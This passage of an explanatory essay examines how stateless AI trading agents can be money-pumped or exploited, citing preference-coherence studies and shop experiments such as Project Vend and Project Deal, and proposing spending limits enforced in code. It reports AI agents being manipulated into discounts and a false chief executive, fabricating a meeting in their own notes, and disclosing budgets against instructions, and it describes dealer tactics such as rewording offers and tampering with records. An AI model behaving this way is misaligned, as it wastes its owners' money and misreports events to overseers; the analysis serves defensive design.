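In practice, approximate methods often do reasonably well. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) reports that, in 60 percent of a large set of test problems, a 2023 method by Cohen and Parmentier found memoryless policies within 20 percent of the best value possible for an agent that can use its whole history. The shortfall combines the loss from having no memory with the loss from an imperfect search.

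Van Zuijlen and Antunes's method improves the policy for one time step, recalculates, and moves to the neighboring step, sweeping forward and then backward. It can't improve all the steps at once, as the standard method does for agents that see the state, because changing the policy at one step alters what an observation at a later step implies about the state. No change makes the policy worse, but the search stops when changing any single step can't improve it, and the resulting policy isn't always the best one.

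The agent with the egg can get stuck in this way. If its policy starts out refusing both dealers, changing either answer alone gains nothing, so the search never finds the $20 from accepting both. A designer can avoid this by starting the search from several policies, including some that accept many trades.

Memory can also be treated as part of what the agent observes. *My Brain is Full* (2013) notes that a policy with a fixed number of memory states is a memoryless policy for a larger problem, in which each state of the world is paired with a state of the memory. In many cases, a little memory was enough to do much better than the best memoryless policy. For the ten-dollar gap, the 20 memory states are enough for the backward-looking half of the Caprice Rule. These states can also be stored outside the agent. If every item came with a receipt listing the best terms the agent had refused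 for the other item, a stateless agent could read the receipt and trade exactly like an agent with memory, as long as nobody tampered with the receipt.

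## Fixed limits in AI agents that buy and sell

A language model that begins every session with an empty conversation is nearly a stateless agent. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they don't change between sessions. The model has no record of an earlier purchase unless the text it reads includes one. Companies already let such models run shops and spend other people's money, so it matters whether a model gives the same answer to the same offer every time.

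### How consistent the models' choices are

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing models with the theorems that economists apply to shoppers. A tester gives the model many combinations of prices and budgets, records what it buys, and computes whether any utility function could explain the purchases. The tester doesn't need correct answers, because the test only compares the model's choices with one another. Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind, based on Afriat's theorem, on GPT-3.5. On average, shrinking the budgets by less than 0.3 percent was enough to remove every contradiction.

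The model chose between only two goods under a limited number of budgets, and Andrews thinks richer settings may be more demanding. Passing the test also wouldn't make a model safe to trade with, because the test doesn't require the model to value a dollar the same every time.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, drawn from a list of 500. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices. But a money pump needs only one cycle, and 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a rate of one in a thousand would leave about 20,000 cycles.

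Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the models are as coherent as this suggests. They took 100 outcomes from the same list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and had the models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives, twenty times per pair. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, this held for all seven versions in only 59.5 percent of cases on average, and in 80.1 percent for the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. Yet when the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time. A model can therefore fall into the three-item loop, preferring version 5 to version 4, version 4 to some alternative, and that alternative to version 5.

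The test is strict, since a version fails if it loses even one more trial out of twenty than the version below it. Most of the curves do rise overall. Ajayi and colleagues reply that the models usually chose one side nearly every time, so the reversals aren't just noise around an even split. Letting a model reason before answering helped a lot, raising the smallest GPT-5.4 model from 25.3 to 58.2 percent.

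Results for moral choices are similar. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each faced 12 sets of vignettes, which differed in severity and presentation order. The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but no model's choices did so in all 12.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered 12 models pairs of investment portfolios with different average returns and risks. The models reliably rejected portfolios that were worse on both counts, and between 86 and 100 percent of the triples were free of cycles, depending on the model. These figures average each pair over both orders, because many models favor an option based on its position in the list. If being listed first is worth a dollar to the model, a dealer can list the new item first every time and charge 99 cents a swap. Buchanan and Foster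 find that such effects change a choice only when the model is nearly indifferent, but the model is nearly indifferent when a dealer charges small amounts for swaps between similar goods.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested for the endowment effect by asking models the most they would pay for everyday goods such as a mug, and the least they would accept to sell them. People usually ask for more than they would pay, but all the models tested did the opposite, which makes a money pump possible. Qwen3-4B, a small model, would pay $7.89 on average and sell for $5.17, so a dealer who sells it an item and buys it back keeps $2.72. Its selling price also depended on how the question described the sale.

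| How the prompt describes the sale | Lowest selling price | Loss per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| The model has just received the item | $5.17 | $2.72 |
| Someone wants to buy a gift the model received | $4.13 | $3.76 |
| The model wants to get rid of the item | $3.84 | $4.05 |

One small model stated these prices, and no money changed hands. Stronger models have come out since and may well do better, but the prices still show how a model can fail the closed-chain test on a simple purchase and resale.

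### Why a model doesn't follow a fixed rule

A language model gives every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, a score, and then usually draws one at random, with higher scores more likely. Buchanan and Foster show that this procedure is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of noisy choice. If the model can only accept or refuse, it accepts with probability

1 / (1 + e^((r − a)/τ)),

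where a and r are its scores for accepting and refusing, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose refusing scores 5 points higher and the temperature is 1. The model then accepts about once in 150 offers. A dealer who can repeat an offer for free will get through sooner or later, as with an agent that tosses a new coin each time.

At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest score, which removes the randomness. The scores still depend on the wording, and the inconsistencies that Ajayi and colleagues found occurred at temperature zero. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of logically related events drawn from stock returns, then computed the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against those answers. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase that profit tenfold.

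A model has a price ceiling for each way of describing an offer, and a dealer who chooses the wording can look for the one with the highest ceiling. Training can narrow the gaps between these ceilings. Andrews suggests putting the same problem to a model in many wordings and penalizing contradictory answers, and Buchanan and Foster trained a model to match chosen attitudes to risk quite precisely. But neither method covers wordings that nobody has tried.

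This is a good reason to put the limits in ordinary code between the model and the money. The model can negotiate freely, but before any payment goes out, a short program checks the item, the price and the current holding, and blocks the trade if the price is over the ceiling. A trade then happens only if both the model and the program accept it, so the combined ceilings can't be higher than the program's. If the program's list passes the score-function test, the whole system is safe from money pumps, however erratic the model is. The model may still lose money by refusing good trades, but those refusals can't start a pump. The program also has to identify the item correctly, because a dealer who sells A− under the name of A can get past it.

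### Shops run by AI agents

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, under which it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Nothing stopped it from selling at a loss before then. Employees talked it into discount codes and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. When an employee questioned the discounts, Claudius announced that it would end them, but it was offering them again within days.

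Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used newer models and added several rules and tools:

- Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item.
- Its prompts required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.
- It could collect payment before ordering.
- A second agent, called Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It announced that all financial decisions needed its approval and that nothing could sell at a margin under 50 percent.

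Claudius still had no access to a payment interface, so it had to go through a human to buy anything.

Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. After Cash became chief executive, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Anthropic counts the required research among the most useful changes and suspects that the shop made money despite Cash. It is hard to say how much any one rule contributed, because the models and prompts also improved and employees had started to tire of haggling.

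Cash's 50 percent rule was a message from one AI agent to another, and Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. The rule also covered only prices. If the shop pays $10 for an item, sells it for $20 and then refunds the $20 to a customer who keeps the item, it has followed the rule and still lost $10. A limit meant to stop money pumps has to cover every way money can leave the shop, including refunds and credits.

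The owners of Andon Market, a San Francisco store, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff, but it also placed large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The products included candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). A single price ceiling per box doesn't prevent this, since every box may be fairly priced. The ceiling has to depend on how many boxes are already on the shelf. Suppose the first unsold box is worth $10 to the shop, the second $5, the third $2 and any further box nothing. If the agent never pays more than a box is worth, it never has more than $17 tied up in candles. It doesn't need to remember its orders, but it needs an accurate count of the stock, because a supplier who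 could secretly remove boxes could keep selling them back to the agent.

An agent that can't see what its owner has may buy something the owner already owns. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees, each with a $100 budget and instructions from a short interview. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human approving any of them. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

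### Limits per trade and limits in total

The simplest limit to write is a cap on each payment. With a cap of $10 per trade, an agent can still spend $10,000 over 1,000 trades, and an agent without memory can't notice the total. Suppose it starts with A and will swap A for B, or B for A, at any price up to $10. Each round trip returns it to A and can cost $20, so 500 round trips can cost $10,000.

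Whoever sets the cap can also give the agent a prepaid card. If the card starts with $200 and nobody tops it up, the agent can lose at most $200, because the remaining balance reflects what it has already spent. A price list that values B at $10 more than A protects the agent even better when it trades these two goods.

| Limit | Most a dealer can take in 1,000 swaps of A and B |
|---|---|
| $10 per trade | $10,000 |
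| $10 per trade, paid from a $200 card | $200 |
| A price list with B worth $10 more than A | $10 |

A price list only covers goods that the designer has valued, though, and a purchasing agent keeps meeting new ones. The card still limits losses on new goods, but it has weaknesses. If the owner adds $200 to it every month, a patient dealer can take $2,400 a year. A dealer who sells the agent twenty pieces of junk at $10 each also uses up the money for whatever the agent was supposed to buy. And if two sessions run at once and both read a balance of $10, both may try to spend it, so the card company has to check the balance when it makes the payment.

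Payment companies have begun to write both kinds of limit into their systems. The protocol in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed records called mandates, one for what the agent is buying and one for the payment. A user who won't be there to approve the purchase signs open mandates in advance. PayPal gives budget, product categories and timing as examples of their conditions. The vendor Eco has a longer list, which includes allowed merchants, allowed payment methods, dates, and rules on how often the agent may buy. It lists a budget separately from an amount range, so a user can limit the total as well as each payment. An amount range can be checked against a single payment, but enforcing a budget requires keeping track of what the agent has already spent.

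Models seem to follow a fixed spending limit better than an approximate target. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 configurations of shopping agents on 291 tasks. All of them kept to the budget less often when the user asked them to spend "around" some amount than when the user gave a maximum or a range. In 36 percent of the approximate cases, the agents spent too little, apparently because they treated the target as an upper limit.

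### Finding a price limit by repeated offers

A dealer who can't pump an agent may still find out the most it will pay. Suppose the agent's limit for some item is $63.27, and the dealer knows only that it lies between $0 and $100. The dealer offers the item at $50 and the agent accepts. The dealer cancels before delivery and offers it again at $75, which the agent refuses. The agent then accepts $62.50 and refuses $68.75. After these four offers, the dealer has narrowed the limit to a range of $6.25, and each further offer can halve that range. Fourteen offers are always enough to find the limit to the cent, because there are 10,001 possible limits and fourteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish 16,384.

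This works only if the dealer can back out after the agent accepts. If every acceptance is a sale, the dealer can instead start at $100 and come down a dollar at a time. The agent refuses 37 times, remembers none of it, and buys at $63, which is 27 cents under its limit. An agent that kept a record of the offers could stop listening after the third.

The agent never pays more than the item is worth to it, so it isn't money-pumped, but it loses its bargaining margin. If the item costs the dealer $40, there is $23.27 to divide between them. An even split would put the price at about $51.64, but a dealer who knows the agent's limit charges $63.27 and takes the agent's $11.63 share as well.

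In practice a dealer may not need fourteen offers. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), many buyer agents told the seller their budget despite instructions not to unless strictly necessary, and some then paid more than the listed retail price. A designer can prevent this disclosure by keeping the limit in the payment code and out of the text that the model reads, so that the dealer has to infer it from refusals.

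Drawing a new limit at random for each offer doesn't help against a dealer who can keep making offers. It does help to assume that dealers will find the limit, and to set it below the item's value for that reason. Suppose the item is worth $60 to the owner, dealers' costs are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and every dealer who can make a profit charges the limit.

| Limit | Share of dealers who sell | Gain per purchase | Average gain per dealer |
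|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 60% | $0 | $0 |
| $50 | 50% | $10 | $5 |
| $30 | 30% | $30 | $9 |
| $20 | 20% | $40 | $8 |

The best limit is $30, half the item's value. The agent then gains $9 per dealer on average, but turns away every dealer whose costs are between $30 and $60, even though both sides could have profited from a trade.

An owner may not notice that an agent bargains badly. In two of the four markets in Anthropic's Project Deal, some people had a weaker model as their agent. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when the stronger model was selling and $38 when the weaker one was. Participants still rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this made no statistically significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those participants had set.

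### No record to erase or falsify

An agent that relies on a record of past trades and offers can be exploited by anyone who can alter that record. The agent with the ten-dollar gap pays $6 for B and then, under the Caprice Rule, swaps back only if it gets its $6 back. If a dealer deletes its note of the first trade, the agent will pay up to $9 to get A back. The round trip then costs it up to $15, and the dealer can repeat it by deleting the next note. A false note of a cheap offer of B can also make the agent refuse good trades.

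Language models can corrupt their own records even when no dealer interferes. In the first phase of the shop, Claudius kept notes because its full history was too long to read at once. At one point it recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place.

A fixed price list can sit in a file that the agent can read but not change, and the owner can compare it with the original at any time. Neither customers' messages nor restarting the agent changes it. Someone must still be able to update it, and that person's authority becomes the obvious target. During a vote on what to call the chief executive agent, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one name. Claudius then announced that another employee, Mihir, was the shop's actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to step in. If Claudius had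 been allowed to edit a price list on its chief executive's orders, Mihir could have set the prices.

If a dealer or the agent itself changes the budget in a signed payment mandate, the signature no longer matches and the payment system can reject the mandate. Enforcing the budget still requires a record of what the agent has spent, but the payment system can keep that record instead of the agent. A dealer who erases the agent's notes then doesn't restore its budget.
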